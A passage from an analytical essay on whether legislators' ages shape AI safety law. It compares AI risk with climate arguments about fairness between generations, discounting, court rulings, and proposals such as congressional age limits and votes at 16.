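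Even if age affects how legislators vote, the effect could be too small to change whether most bills pass. If every extra ten years of age lowered a member's chance of voting for an AI safety bill by 2 percentage points, a House that was ten years younger on average would produce about nine more votes for the bill (435 × 0.02). That would change the outcome only if the vote were very close.

Presidents, governors and heads of agencies are more like mayors, because one person can sign, veto or delay. But a bill's content may matter more than any trait of the person deciding on it. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI systems in September 2024, when he was 56, and signed a less strict one a year later.

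The mayors in these studies were also younger than the leaders critics of Congress have in mind. The Brazilian researchers compared candidates around 30 with rivals who were mostly in their forties and fifties, and McClean used 50 as the cutoff. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether an 80-year-old senator differs from one aged 60, though the number of years a person has left should matter most at those ages, if it matters at all.

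Youth could also have a weaker effect on AI law than on forests and daycare, because an ambitious young politician can't easily take credit for preventing an AI catastrophe. Parents notice a new nursery and satellites record a surviving forest, but nobody sees anything happen when a safety rule works. However, young mayors in the Amazon seem to have protected the forest even though most of its benefit goes to people who can't vote for them.

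None of the studies of mayors tests whether familiarity with technology affects decisions. Any such effect would have to show up in decisions about AI.

### Who sponsors AI bills

The table lists lead sponsors of some prominent bills on advanced AI from 2025 and 2026. It gives each sponsor's age on January 3, 2025, the date Pew used to calculate the median ages of the House and Senate. Pew's medians don't cover state legislatures.

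| Sponsor | Bill | Age | Compared with chamber's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | Ban on superintelligence, US Senate | 83 | 19 years older |
| Richard Durbin (Democrat) | AI LEAD Act, US Senate | 80 | 15 years older |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate | 78 | 14 years older |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | AI Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate | 45 | 20 years younger |
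| Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence, US House | 35 | 22 years younger |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat) | SB 53, California Senate | 54 | – |
| Andrew Gounardes (Democrat) | RAISE Act, New York Senate | 39 | – |
| Alex Bores (Democrat) | RAISE Act, New York Assembly | 34 | – |
| Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | RISE Act, US Senate | 70 | 6 years older |
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | SANDBOX Act, US Senate | 54 | 11 years younger |

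The first eight people want stricter rules. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over harm from their products, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require federal testing of advanced systems before release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The last two, Lummis and Cruz, want lighter rules. Lummis would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose more about their models, and Cruz would let companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations.

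The median age of the five members of Congress who want stricter rules is 78. Adding the three state legislators lowers it to about 50. The table leaves out several newer federal proposals, and adding a few more names could move the median again. Some of the closest partners are also far apart in age, with 34 years between Hawley and Blumenthal and nearly 48 between Sanders and Casar.

The table includes too few senators to show that older ones care more about AI's dangers. Three of the four senators who want stricter rules are older than the median, but if age made no difference, at least three of the four would still be older about 31 percent of the time, the same chance as getting at least three heads in four coin flips. Party fits the table better than age does. Seven of the eight supporters of stricter rules are Democrats or, like Sanders, sit with them, and both supporters of lighter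 rules are Republicans. Hawley, a Republican who wants stricter rules, is the exception, and ten people are too few to measure the effect of party either.

Lead sponsors are also an unusual group. Cruz chairs the committee that handles much of the Senate's work on technology, and Durbin was the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. A new member with the same opinions might only cosponsor someone else's bill. California legislators can serve only twelve years, which limits how many old and experienced sponsors the state can have. A list of sponsors also leaves out everyone who did nothing about AI, and inaction is what critics of older officials complain about.

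### Asking officials directly

A survey could include officials who never sponsor legislation. The interviews by Otterbein and colleagues were mostly about whether politicians use chatbots, so they don't fill this gap. An official can use a chatbot every day without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

A better survey would use questions that pollsters already ask the public, sample officials at random, keep their answers anonymous and publish the results by age within each party. It would need to be fairly large. If opinion were evenly split, the difference between 100 younger officials and 100 older ones would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would fall to about 4 points. Congress is too small for a survey of that size, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, many of whom have already considered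 AI bills.

### Votes that could separate the explanations

The best-known votes on AI in Congress so far provide almost no evidence about the effect of age. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left almost no disagreement for age to explain. The House had passed the ban in May, 215 to 214, but as a small part of a large tax and spending package on which members voted almost entirely by party.

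A useful analysis would need votes that concern only AI and that divide members within each party. Researchers could then compare older and younger members of the same party whose districts have similar politics and similar shares of older voters. They would also have to account for committee seats, years in office and donations from the AI industry. They can separate the effect of age from that of years in office because some people first enter Congress at 35 and others at 70.

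Members who have announced their retirement would be especially informative because they don't have another election to win. If the 80-year-olds among them still cared less about AI's distant dangers than the 55-year-olds, having fewer years left to live would be a plausible reason. If retiring members instead voted differently from colleagues of the same age who were running again, career concerns would be the more likely explanation. To test whether familiarity with AI matters, researchers could offer AI training to a random half of members or their staff and compare later votes.

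Comparing near-term and distant harms would provide another check. If older members opposed rules against an AI-assisted attack that could come next year as strongly as rules against dangers decades away, having fewer years left to live would probably not be the reason.

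## Whether climate arguments about fairness between generations apply to AI

Most arguments for protecting later generations from climate change assume that the harm arrives decades after the decisions that cause it. If AI caused a catastrophe within ten or twenty years, most of the victims would be people alive today, and governments would have reason to prevent it even if they ignored later generations. The climate arguments that some harms can't be undone and that young people would lose more of their lives would still apply. Duties to people not yet born matter most for slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions. Court rulings on climate are hard to apply to AI because they rely on a measured stock of carbon, and AI has no equivalent.

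### Weighing a harm in the next century

Cutting emissions costs money now and brings most of its benefits decades later. To compare the two, economists convert later benefits into today's money with a yearly discount rate, which they often take from a formula by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The product ηg is the part of the discount rate that comes from later people being richer.

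In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. He called for immediate deep cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a slower start and used a rate of about 5.5 percent, with δ at 1.5 percent, η at 2 and g at about 2 percent. His rate falls as growth slows, and Drupp, Freeman and colleagues put it at 4.5 percent in the long term in *Discounting disentangled* (2018). They also asked more than 200 experts on discounting which rate governments should use for projects lasting over a century, and the median answer was 2 percent.

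The table shows how much a future harm of 100 counts today at each rate.

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1.4% | 87 | 25 |
| Median expert, 2% | 82 | 14 |
| Nordhaus, long term, 4.5% | 64 | 1.2 |
| Nordhaus, 5.5% | 59 | 0.5 |

Stern's discount rate gives about fifty times as much weight as Nordhaus's 5.5 percent to a harm a century away, but one and a half times as much to a harm ten years away.

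Stern chose his δ on ethical grounds, because he thought governments should treat all generations equally. Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people actually get on their investments. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, sided with Nordhaus and called Stern's approach "paternalistic", since it ignores the preference for the present that people show when they save. The Oxford philosopher John Broome, in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025), replies that Nordhaus and Weitzman rely on an ethical theory without recognising it as one. He has a point, because using market returns lets today's savers decide how much later people count, and later people can't take part in the market. But market returns also matter because they affect how much later generations inherit. If a government can earn 5.5 percent by investing money for them,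 spending it on a project that returns 2 percent leaves them poorer, provided that the government would have kept the investment for them.

The Stern Review discounts future welfare by 0.1 percent a year to account for the risk of human extinction, rather than out of impatience. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to benefit from today's emissions cuts. Over a century, that yearly risk adds up to a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction.

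The experts in the survey disagreed most about δ. Their most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. They agreed more on the overall rate. 92 percent of them would accept some value between 1 and 3 percent, and over three quarters would accept 2 percent.

### Discounting a harm ten years away

Weitzman shows how much depends on the rate with a simple trade. Suppose the world gives up 1 percent of its income now to prevent damage worth 5 percent of its income a century later. The ratio of benefits to costs is

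5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

With Stern's values the ratio is 4.5, so the trade is worthwhile. Weitzman thought most economists would find a δ of 2 percent, growth of 2 percent and an η of 2 reasonable. Those values give a discount rate of 6 percent and a ratio of about 0.1, which makes the trade a bad one.

If the same damage came from AI in ten years, the 100 in the formula would become 10. The ratio would be about 5 with Stern's values and 3.4 with Nordhaus's, so the trade would be worthwhile either way. Someone who thinks AI could do serious damage in the 2030s doesn't need to choose between the two.

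The ηg part of the discount rate reflects the smaller benefit richer people get from an extra dollar. It shouldn't reduce the weight of their deaths, because being richer doesn't make staying alive less valuable to them. If only δ applies, 100 deaths a century from now count as 90 with Stern's value and 23 with Nordhaus's, while 100 deaths ten years from now count as 99 and 86. Most of the gap between the two economists at a century therefore comes from assumptions about wealth, which matter little for a catastrophe that kills people.

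AI might also greatly increase growth, which would make the difference between money and lives much larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers growth of 30 percent a year. At that rate, even Stern's values give a discount rate of about 30 percent, so a loss of $100 in ten years counts as only about $7 today. A young person who complains that AI will cost her some income in 2036 would have a weak case, because nearly everyone would be much richer by then. This reasoning fails if the gains go to other people and she stays poor, since g is an average.

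The risk of a catastrophe that people survive lowers the discount rate, because it might leave later generations poorer than we are. Under a formula from Drupp and colleagues, the rate is 4 percent with no pure time preference, an η of 2 and steady growth of 2 percent. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income cuts it to 0.9 percent.

Stern treats δ as the yearly chance of extinction, which creates a problem when his method is applied to AI. If that chance were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, his discount rate would rise to 2.3 percent, and a climate harm of 100 a century from now would count as 10 instead of 25. This makes sense for climate policy, which takes other causes of extinction as given, but AI policy shouldn't discount the future because of a risk the policy could reduce.

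### A case that leaves out later generations

Stern's case for fast action on the climate depended on a low discount rate, but economists who study AI risk reach strong conclusions without one. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year and assumes that advanced AI would bring growth of 30 percent, yet it concludes that society should develop such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

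*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives no weight to future generations in its main calculation. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. The baseline case assumes that AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 percent over the next decade. It also assumes that spending can remove up to half of that risk, and that spending one year's entire national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1 percent is justified.

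The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption about how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk, because nobody has measured this. Jones finds that spending nothing is best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They use published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They think governments should prevent such disasters for the sake of people already alive, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on the vast number of possible future people. Basing policy on those future people would also justify extreme sacrifices today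 for tiny reductions in risk, which most people would not accept.

Young and old people can make this argument equally easily, without claiming to speak for people not yet born. It supports preventing the catastrophe, whoever is in office, but not giving younger people more power.

### Duties to people who do not exist yet

Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, gave the best-known legal account of duties to later generations in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) summarizes her as arguing that each generation holds the planet in trust and owes the next a comparable inheritance. Brown Weiss derives three principles from this. People should conserve options by leaving enough natural and cultural variety for later generations to solve their own problems, conserve quality by passing on the planet in no worse condition than they received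 it, and conserve access so that everyone can use what earlier generations left.

With climate change, the first two principles usually agree, since a hotter planet is worse to live on and leaves fewer choices. With AI they can conflict. People in 2100 might be healthier and richer than anyone today but unable to change how AI systems run their economy or government. Their inheritance would be excellent in quality but terrible in options, because no later generation could decide to live differently.

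Future generations also cannot defend themselves. They "have no vote", as the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice's *Intergenerational Solidarity* puts it, and a few governments have appointed commissioners to speak for them. They cannot return a favour or punish a wrong either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that this lack of reciprocity makes some people doubt that justice applies between generations that never meet. That doubt hardly applies to an AI catastrophe in the 2030s, because nearly all the victims would be alive now, and most of them can vote, strike or sue. Many of today's children would also be old enough to vote before the catastrophe came.

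In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner calls the central problem of climate policy a "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes benefits for itself and leaves the burdens to the next. Gardiner points out that these burdens build up because every generation faces the same temptation. This describes AI well only if the harm is slow. An executive who releases a dangerous system that fails five years later is being reckless with the lives of his contemporaries, and probably his own, rather than passing the burden to the next generation.

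Gardiner also objects that later generations are subject to the arbitrary and apparently unaccountable power of earlier ones. This objection may be stronger for AI than for climate. Each generation can change its energy policy, though it has to live with the carbon already in the air. If one generation builds AI that nobody can later correct or switch off, it makes that choice for everyone who follows. The objection would hold even if the AI treated people well.

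### Whether later people could complain

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes it hard to say that climate policy harms people in the distant future. A large change in energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. After a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Someone who lives in a damaged climate in 2200 therefore can't say that the policy that caused the damage made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, it is unclear whom the policy has wronged.

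Parfit thought the policy was still wrong. He proposed comparing outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of people will live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which the people who live are worse off. Another reply is that people have a right to a decent minimum, such as clean water and safety, and that earlier people violate this right if they knowingly create conditions in which later people fall below it. A third reply is that many victims of climate change are already alive. Some philosophers accept the puzzle's conclusion and deny that anyone has been wronged.

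The non-identity problem does not excuse a reckless AI developer whose system kills people in ten years, because everyone over ten at that time would have existed whatever the developer did. The problem does apply in full to a gradual loss of human control that is complete in 2150. In that case, the reply about a decent minimum works quite well if the minimum includes some say over how one is governed. A comfortable person without any political power would then have a complaint, even though she owes her existence to the policy she is complaining about.

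These replies are harder to apply to extinction. Extinction leaves no later people to fall below any minimum, and Parfit's comparison doesn't cover it because the number of people differs so much between extinction and survival. Those who think extinction is bad for the sake of future generations have to argue that it is a loss if happy people never exist. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject that claim.

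The puzzle also weakens a common argument for developing AI quickly, that delay would harm later generations. Suppose governments pause AI for ten years, and medicine in 2200 is less advanced as a result. A patient in 2200 can't complain that the pause harmed her, since she too would not have existed without it. People who want faster AI development for the sake of later generations need a principle like Parfit's as much as their opponents do.

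### Unequal exposure over a lifetime

*Intergenerational inequities in exposure to climate extremes* (Thiery et al., 2021) compares generations using only people who had already been born. It combines climate models with population and life expectancy data to estimate how many extreme events people born in different years will live through. On average, a person born in 1960 will experience about 4 heatwaves of a kind that was once very rare. A child born in 2020 will experience about 30 if governments do only what they had pledged by 2021, or about 18 if warming is held to 1.5°C.

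A follow-up study, *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (Grant et al., 2025), estimates how many people will live through a number of heatwaves that fewer than one person in 10,000 would have experienced without human-made warming. About 16 percent of people born in 1960 will experience that many. Among people born in 2020, 52 percent will if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 92 percent will if it reaches 3.5°C.

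Younger people face more harm from climate change than older people because they will be alive for longer and because the climate they live in will be worse. The first reason applies to any lasting danger. If AI carried a constant 0.5 percent yearly risk of killing everyone, a 25-year-old American with 54 years left would have roughly a 23 percent chance of being killed by it, and an 80-year-old about a 4 percent chance. If all the risk fell in the next few years, their chances would be much closer together.

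But even if young and old people were equally likely to die, the young would lose many more years of life. This form of the climate argument transfers best to AI because it doesn't depend on a long delay before the harm or on any duty to people who don't yet exist.

These arguments don't imply that every AI policy should favour the young. Someone who cares about complete lives could say that a 25-year-old with a fatal illness has the strongest claim to faster medical AI, since she has had the fewest years. Thiery's group could estimate exposure to heatwaves by year of birth because heatwaves have long records and well-tested models. Researchers can't yet do the same for AI harms. Human extinction, for example, can happen only once, so there is no past record from which to estimate the risk.

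### What the climate courts decided

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints that Luisa Neubauer, a young climate activist, and others had brought against the country's climate law. The law set detailed limits on emissions up to 2030 but not after it. Scientific advisers had estimated how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and the court found that the permitted emissions would use up most of it by 2030. People who were young in 2021 would then have to make drastic cuts, which would severely restrict their freedom because almost everything people do still involves emissions. The court ordered parliament to set targets for the years after 2030. Parliament also raised the target for 2030 and brought forward the date for climate neutrality to 2045.

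The complainants won on the basis of their own rights. The court accepted that the state has a duty towards future generations, but people who don't exist yet could not have brought the case.

This reasoning depends on a fixed limit on emissions, under which a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 is a tonne that Germans can't emit in 2035. AI has no equivalent limit for an older generation to use up. Officials could measure the computing power that developers use for training, but nobody knows how much is too much, and better methods let developers get more from the same chips. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who now warns about it, said people know how to limit climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

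Part of the German argument could still apply. Suppose lax rules today let hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI systems that later prove unsafe. Governments might then have to shut those systems down in a hurry, and young people would bear most of the disruption. A court could see this as unfairly delaying the burden, even though AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget. But it would need strong evidence that the shutdown was likely, and such evidence doesn't exist yet.

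In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women, most of them in their seventies, had brought the case, arguing that heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. Among other failings, the court noted that Switzerland had not set a limit on its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. On the same day it rejected a case by six young people from Portugal, mainly because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first and because the other countries they sued had no jurisdiction over them.

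Older people can thus be the most exposed to the early effects of a long-run problem. The same could happen with AI, for example if criminals used cloned voices mainly to defraud older people. Present vulnerability is a separate ground for a claim from years of future exposure, and the Swiss women needed only present vulnerability.

The International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, after a campaign started by Pacific island law students. The opinion is an authoritative statement of the law but isn't binding. The judges found that customary international law, as well as treaties, requires all states to take careful steps to prevent significant harm to the climate. They said fairness between generations should guide how states' duties are interpreted, but doesn't create separate duties.

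Of the three decisions, this one is probably the most useful to people who want international rules on AI, because it draws on the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, which is older and broader than climate law. Lawyers would still have to show that the duty covers AI. The court was considering environmental damage and could rely on reports that governments had approved line by line. A state accused of allowing dangerous AI would dispute both that the duty covers this kind of harm and the evidence for it.

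### Harm that cannot be undone

*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, from Resources, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that both could do global and irreversible damage, but that the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, whereas some AI experts fear a catastrophe within years. *Governing the unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that people who work on AI governance surprisingly rarely draw on climate research about tipping points and lock-in, where early choices can become too hard to reverse.

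Governments have a reason to delay AI if it might cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, even an unlikely one. They can still launch AI after a pause, but they can't reverse a launch that goes wrong. Jones cites a similar result from Acemoglu and Lensman, that society may do best to adopt a powerful technology later if it might do permanent damage. This argument doesn't depend on when the harm would come.

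Irreversible harm also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) rejects the comparison for this reason. Overfishing and climate change start out as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all stopped. As the damage becomes visible, cooperation starts to look worthwhile. act65 argues that with AGI, the damage may become visible only when it is too late, and that the reward for getting there first is far larger.

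This is too hopeful about the climate. Visible damage helps only if those who would have to pay for the cuts suffer enough of it, and Gardiner argues that they often don't. It may also be too gloomy about AI. A company or country gains little from winning the race if it loses control of what it built, so competitors who believed in that danger would have a selfish reason to stop. People could also learn about the risk from smaller shocks. *Resources* calls Anthropic's Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banks, a warning shot, and cites reports that the White House might start reviewing new models before release.

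### What a pause would cost later people

Burning less coal mainly burdens the people who would have used the energy. Their grandchildren may inherit a slightly smaller economy but a better climate. Pausing AI could burden later generations much more, because they too would have benefited from the medicine and wealth that AI might bring.

Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. After a ten-year pause, people at every later date would have less than half the income they would have had without the pause. They would still be very rich after a few decades of fast growth, so by the logic of η the lost income would matter less and less to them. A person born in 2080 would probably have the main treatments either way. The people who lose most from a pause are those who die during it, most of whom are old today.

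Fairness to later generations therefore favours a pause if it makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, since later people would lose some income from the delay but everything from extinction. If the pause did nothing for safety, they would lose that income for no benefit. Some economists think delay could raise the total risk. Jones describes work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a dangerous period when it can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth might then shorten that period, but only if people spend the new wealth on safety and AI isn't itself the main danger.

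Brown Weiss's principle about options gives another reason to prefer a temporary pause to a permanent ban or a launch that nobody could reverse. A pause lets the next generation decide whether to build advanced AI, while the other two would take away that choice.

### Disagreement over the size of the risk

Scientists agree that global warming is happening, though they still disagree about its speed and amount. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on the deep uncertainty in both problems, describes how scientists put climate change on the political agenda before they had settled the size of the danger, by presenting it as an uncertain but possibly catastrophic threat to security. People who warn about AI are trying something similar with much less agreement behind them. An issue of *Intergenerational Justice Review* edited by Tremmel, Clover and Rutsche (2022) shows this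 contrast, since it includes an article on climate and human rights while its article on AI is about "unknown risks".

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Such estimates are unreliable. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded questions, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use.

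Weitzman treated emission cuts as insurance against uncertain climate outcomes. He thought Stern had chosen the wrong discount rate but might still be right to want strong action, because there was a small chance of a ruinous outcome that ordinary savings couldn't offset. *Resources* applies the same reasoning to AI. A government can act on a risk it considers unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

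How much to spend on this insurance still depends on the probability of extinction. In Jones's model, with his other baseline values unchanged, the best level of spending is zero if the risk is below about 0.24 percent. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the best level is 8.3 percent of national income, and at 5 percent it would be about a third. No government could usefully spend a third of its country's income on AI safety, so the model shouldn't be trusted at risks that high. At lower risks, it helps show which differences in probability estimates matter to the dispute over spending. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent should both want much more spending than there is now. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent can reasonably disagree with both, whatever their age or their view of what later generations deserve.

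### Choices that still depend on later people

Some policies are hard to justify unless later generations' interests count. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help civilisation recover after a disaster. These would do little for most people alive now, so a cost-benefit analysis based on present people's interests won't justify large ones. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on such projects as today's citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future, and that people who care about the far future can try to persuade others to pay more.

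Sharing out AI's profits is another such choice. *Resources* proposes taxing AI and putting some of the money into a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil revenue. The fund would serve Brown Weiss's principle of access, because people born in 2080 would receive some of the gains from decisions they had no part in. Older taxpayers would get little from it and might prefer the money now.

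Climate arguments about fairness between generations apply directly to the environmental harm AI causes. *Environmental Slow AI* points out that users see a chat window but not the data centre, cooling equipment or chip factory behind it, and argues that developers should consider the harm to later generations when they design their systems. The emissions from powering a data centre stay in the air for centuries, and a carbon budget applies to them exactly as it did in the German court case. In the Annenberg surveys, younger and older Americans differ more on environmental harm than on any other harm from AI.

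The hardest case is a slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, in which no single step looks dangerous and people's loss of control becomes permanent only after most of today's legislators have died. Their constituents might be better off at every stage. Each step could pass a cost-benefit analysis limited to people alive now, and the strongest objections would have to rest on duties to later generations, who couldn't reverse the transfer.

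## Whether changing the ages of decision-makers would help

Most proposals for shifting political power towards younger people would take effect too late to shape the AI laws of the next few years, and there is little evidence that they would make those laws more careful. They are easier to justify as remedies for unfair representation. Expert staff and citizens' assemblies could start work within a year or two and don't depend on having younger lawmakers, but lawmakers are free to ignore both.

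### Upper age limits

North Dakota voters approved the first age limit for members of Congress on June 11, 2024, with 60.88 percent of the vote and turnout of about 20 percent. According to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota becomes the first state to set age limits*, the measure bars anyone who would turn 81 by December 31 of the year before their term ends. Because Senate terms last six years and House terms two, the measure excludes Senate candidates from about age 75 and House candidates from about 79.

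The limit probably wouldn't survive a legal challenge. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* that states can't add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Congressional Age Limits Initiative (2024)* cites law professor Jason Marisam, who says the measure appears unconstitutional under that ruling. If a court blocks the limit, a fallback clause would keep candidates who are too old off the ballot, but the Arkansas rule that the Court struck down in 1995 also restricted who could appear on the ballot.

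A lawsuit would at least give the Court a chance to reconsider its position. Dura notes in *North Dakota voters just approved an age limit for congressional candidates* that whoever sued would have to show that the limit harmed them, so the most likely plaintiff is a candidate who is too old to run. John Hoeven, the older of the state's two senators, is 69. If he won another term in 2028, he would be only 77 at the end of 2034, so the limit would not bar him.

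A national age limit would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. America Magazine's *It is time to consider age limits for our political leaders* (2026) proposes an amendment restricting high office to people under 75. The public would probably approve. In July 2026, 83 percent of registered voters supported a maximum age for Congress, according to Change Research's *Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials* (2026). Among those supporters, 82 percent preferred a limit of 65, 70 or 75, so roughly two-thirds of registered voters favored a limit at least as strict as the one the magazine proposes.

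The states took about a hundred days to ratify the 1971 amendment that gave 18-year-olds the vote, but almost four years to ratify the one that limits presidents to two terms. The two-term amendment exempted the president then in office. Members of Congress would probably want the same exemption, and if they got it, an age limit might not change Congress much until well into the 2030s.

An age limit would make AI policy more careful only if older officials neglect AI's dangers, and the studies of officeholders don't show that having fewer years left to live causes neglect. Deaths in office are a better reason for a limit, and they may already have affected a vote on AI. Craig (2026), in *Age Limits for Federal Office Are Wildly Popular*, points out that the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote in 2025, shortly after the death of Gerry Connolly, a Democrat. The bill included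 the ban on state AI laws. Two other Democrats had died earlier that year, but of the three, only Raúl Grijalva had been 75 or older on election day, so the magazine's limit would have kept out only him.

### What a limit would do to the Senate

On December 5, 2026, the median age of senators was 66.6. The table shows what would happen if every senator at or above a given age left that day. The last column assumes that each replacement is 53.9 years old, the median age of the senators who arrived after the 2024 election.

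| Senators who leave | Number | Median age of those who stay | Median age after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| 80 and over | 8 | 66.1 | 64.8 |
| 75 and over | 22 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| 70 and over | 37 | 61.3 | 54.0 |
| 65 and over | 57 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

A limit of 80 makes little difference because removing one of the oldest people moves the median by only half a place in the age ranking. Replacing that person with someone younger than the median moves it by another half place. In practice, some newcomers would be over 60, so the figures in the last column are probably a little too low for limits of 75 and 80.

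An age limit of 75 would lower the Senate's median age by seven years and its average age by between five and six. If age had the effect assumed in the earlier House example, the younger Senate would cast about one more vote for an AI safety bill.

An age limit might not produce even that vote, because the effect depends on which people it removes. A limit of 80 would remove Bernie Sanders, Richard Durbin and Richard Blumenthal, three of the four senators listed earlier as lead sponsors of strict AI bills, but keep Ted Cruz and Cynthia Lummis, who want lighter rules.

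### Youth quotas

Age limits would probably leave many politicians just below the maximum age, as Moyn concedes in his New York Times essay *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* (2026). He suggests that the United States also consider quotas for different age groups, which several countries already have in some form.

Some countries reserve seats in parliament for young people. Uganda reserves five of more than 500, and Rwanda reserves two of the 80 in its lower house. Other quotas apply to candidates. Tunisia's 2014 election law required party lists in districts with at least four seats to include someone aged 35 or under among the first four names. A candidate on a list may still not win a seat, particularly if the party is small and wins only one.

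Such quotas are far too small to give younger adults a proportional share of seats. People aged 40 and under would need about 173 of the 435 House seats to match their share of American adults, but they won 36 in 2024. Reserving another 137 seats for them would be hard because each district elects only one member, and the Constitution would again be an obstacle. A party could adopt a quota for its own candidates without a change in the law, possibly by 2028, but its primary voters could still choose someone older.

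Quotas fit best with the argument that younger people deserve an equal say. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* reports that the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, for example, defends quotas on grounds other than foresight. The evidence that quotas would produce more careful AI laws is as thin as it is for age limits.

### Voting at 16

Austria lowered its voting age to 16 for all elections in 2007, and Scotland did so for its 2014 independence referendum and then for Scottish elections. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), people in Austria, Scotland and Germany who could vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than those who had to wait until 18. One likely reason is that many 16-year-olds live at home and attend school, while many 18-year-olds have just moved. Austrians who gained the vote at 16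 or 17 were also more satisfied with democracy than older voters.

The society campaigns for votes at 16, and its briefing summarises favourable research. Scotland's first 16-year-old voters also started with an unusually exciting referendum, which may have made voting more of a habit than an ordinary election would have. The findings support the claim that younger people will use a larger say if they get one, but none concerns long-term policy, so they don't show that younger people would use it to prevent distant harms.

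The British government wants to extend the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds for all UK elections. *Votes at 16* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026) argues that today's decisions "will have an enduring impact on their entire lives", the same reason young AI activists give. The bill has passed the House of Commons and was at committee stage in the House of Lords in late November 2026. *Representation of the People Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists amendments that would keep the voting age at 18 for Commons elections, set it at 17, or require a referendum on the change within two years.

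If the bill becomes law, its main effect on AI policy would come through the next general election, due by August 2029. About 1.6 million people would gain the vote, roughly 3 percent of those old enough to vote, lowering the median age of potential voters by about a year. Higher turnout among young adults could matter more. In a survey after the 2024 election, 65 percent of people aged 18 to 24 said they had voted, compared with 89 percent of those aged 66 and over, though such surveys tend to overstate turnout. Closing that gap would add somewhat more young voters than lowering the voting age. The University of Bath paper *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* recommends compulsory voting, which would close the gap while still giving everyone one vote.

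### Votes weighted by age

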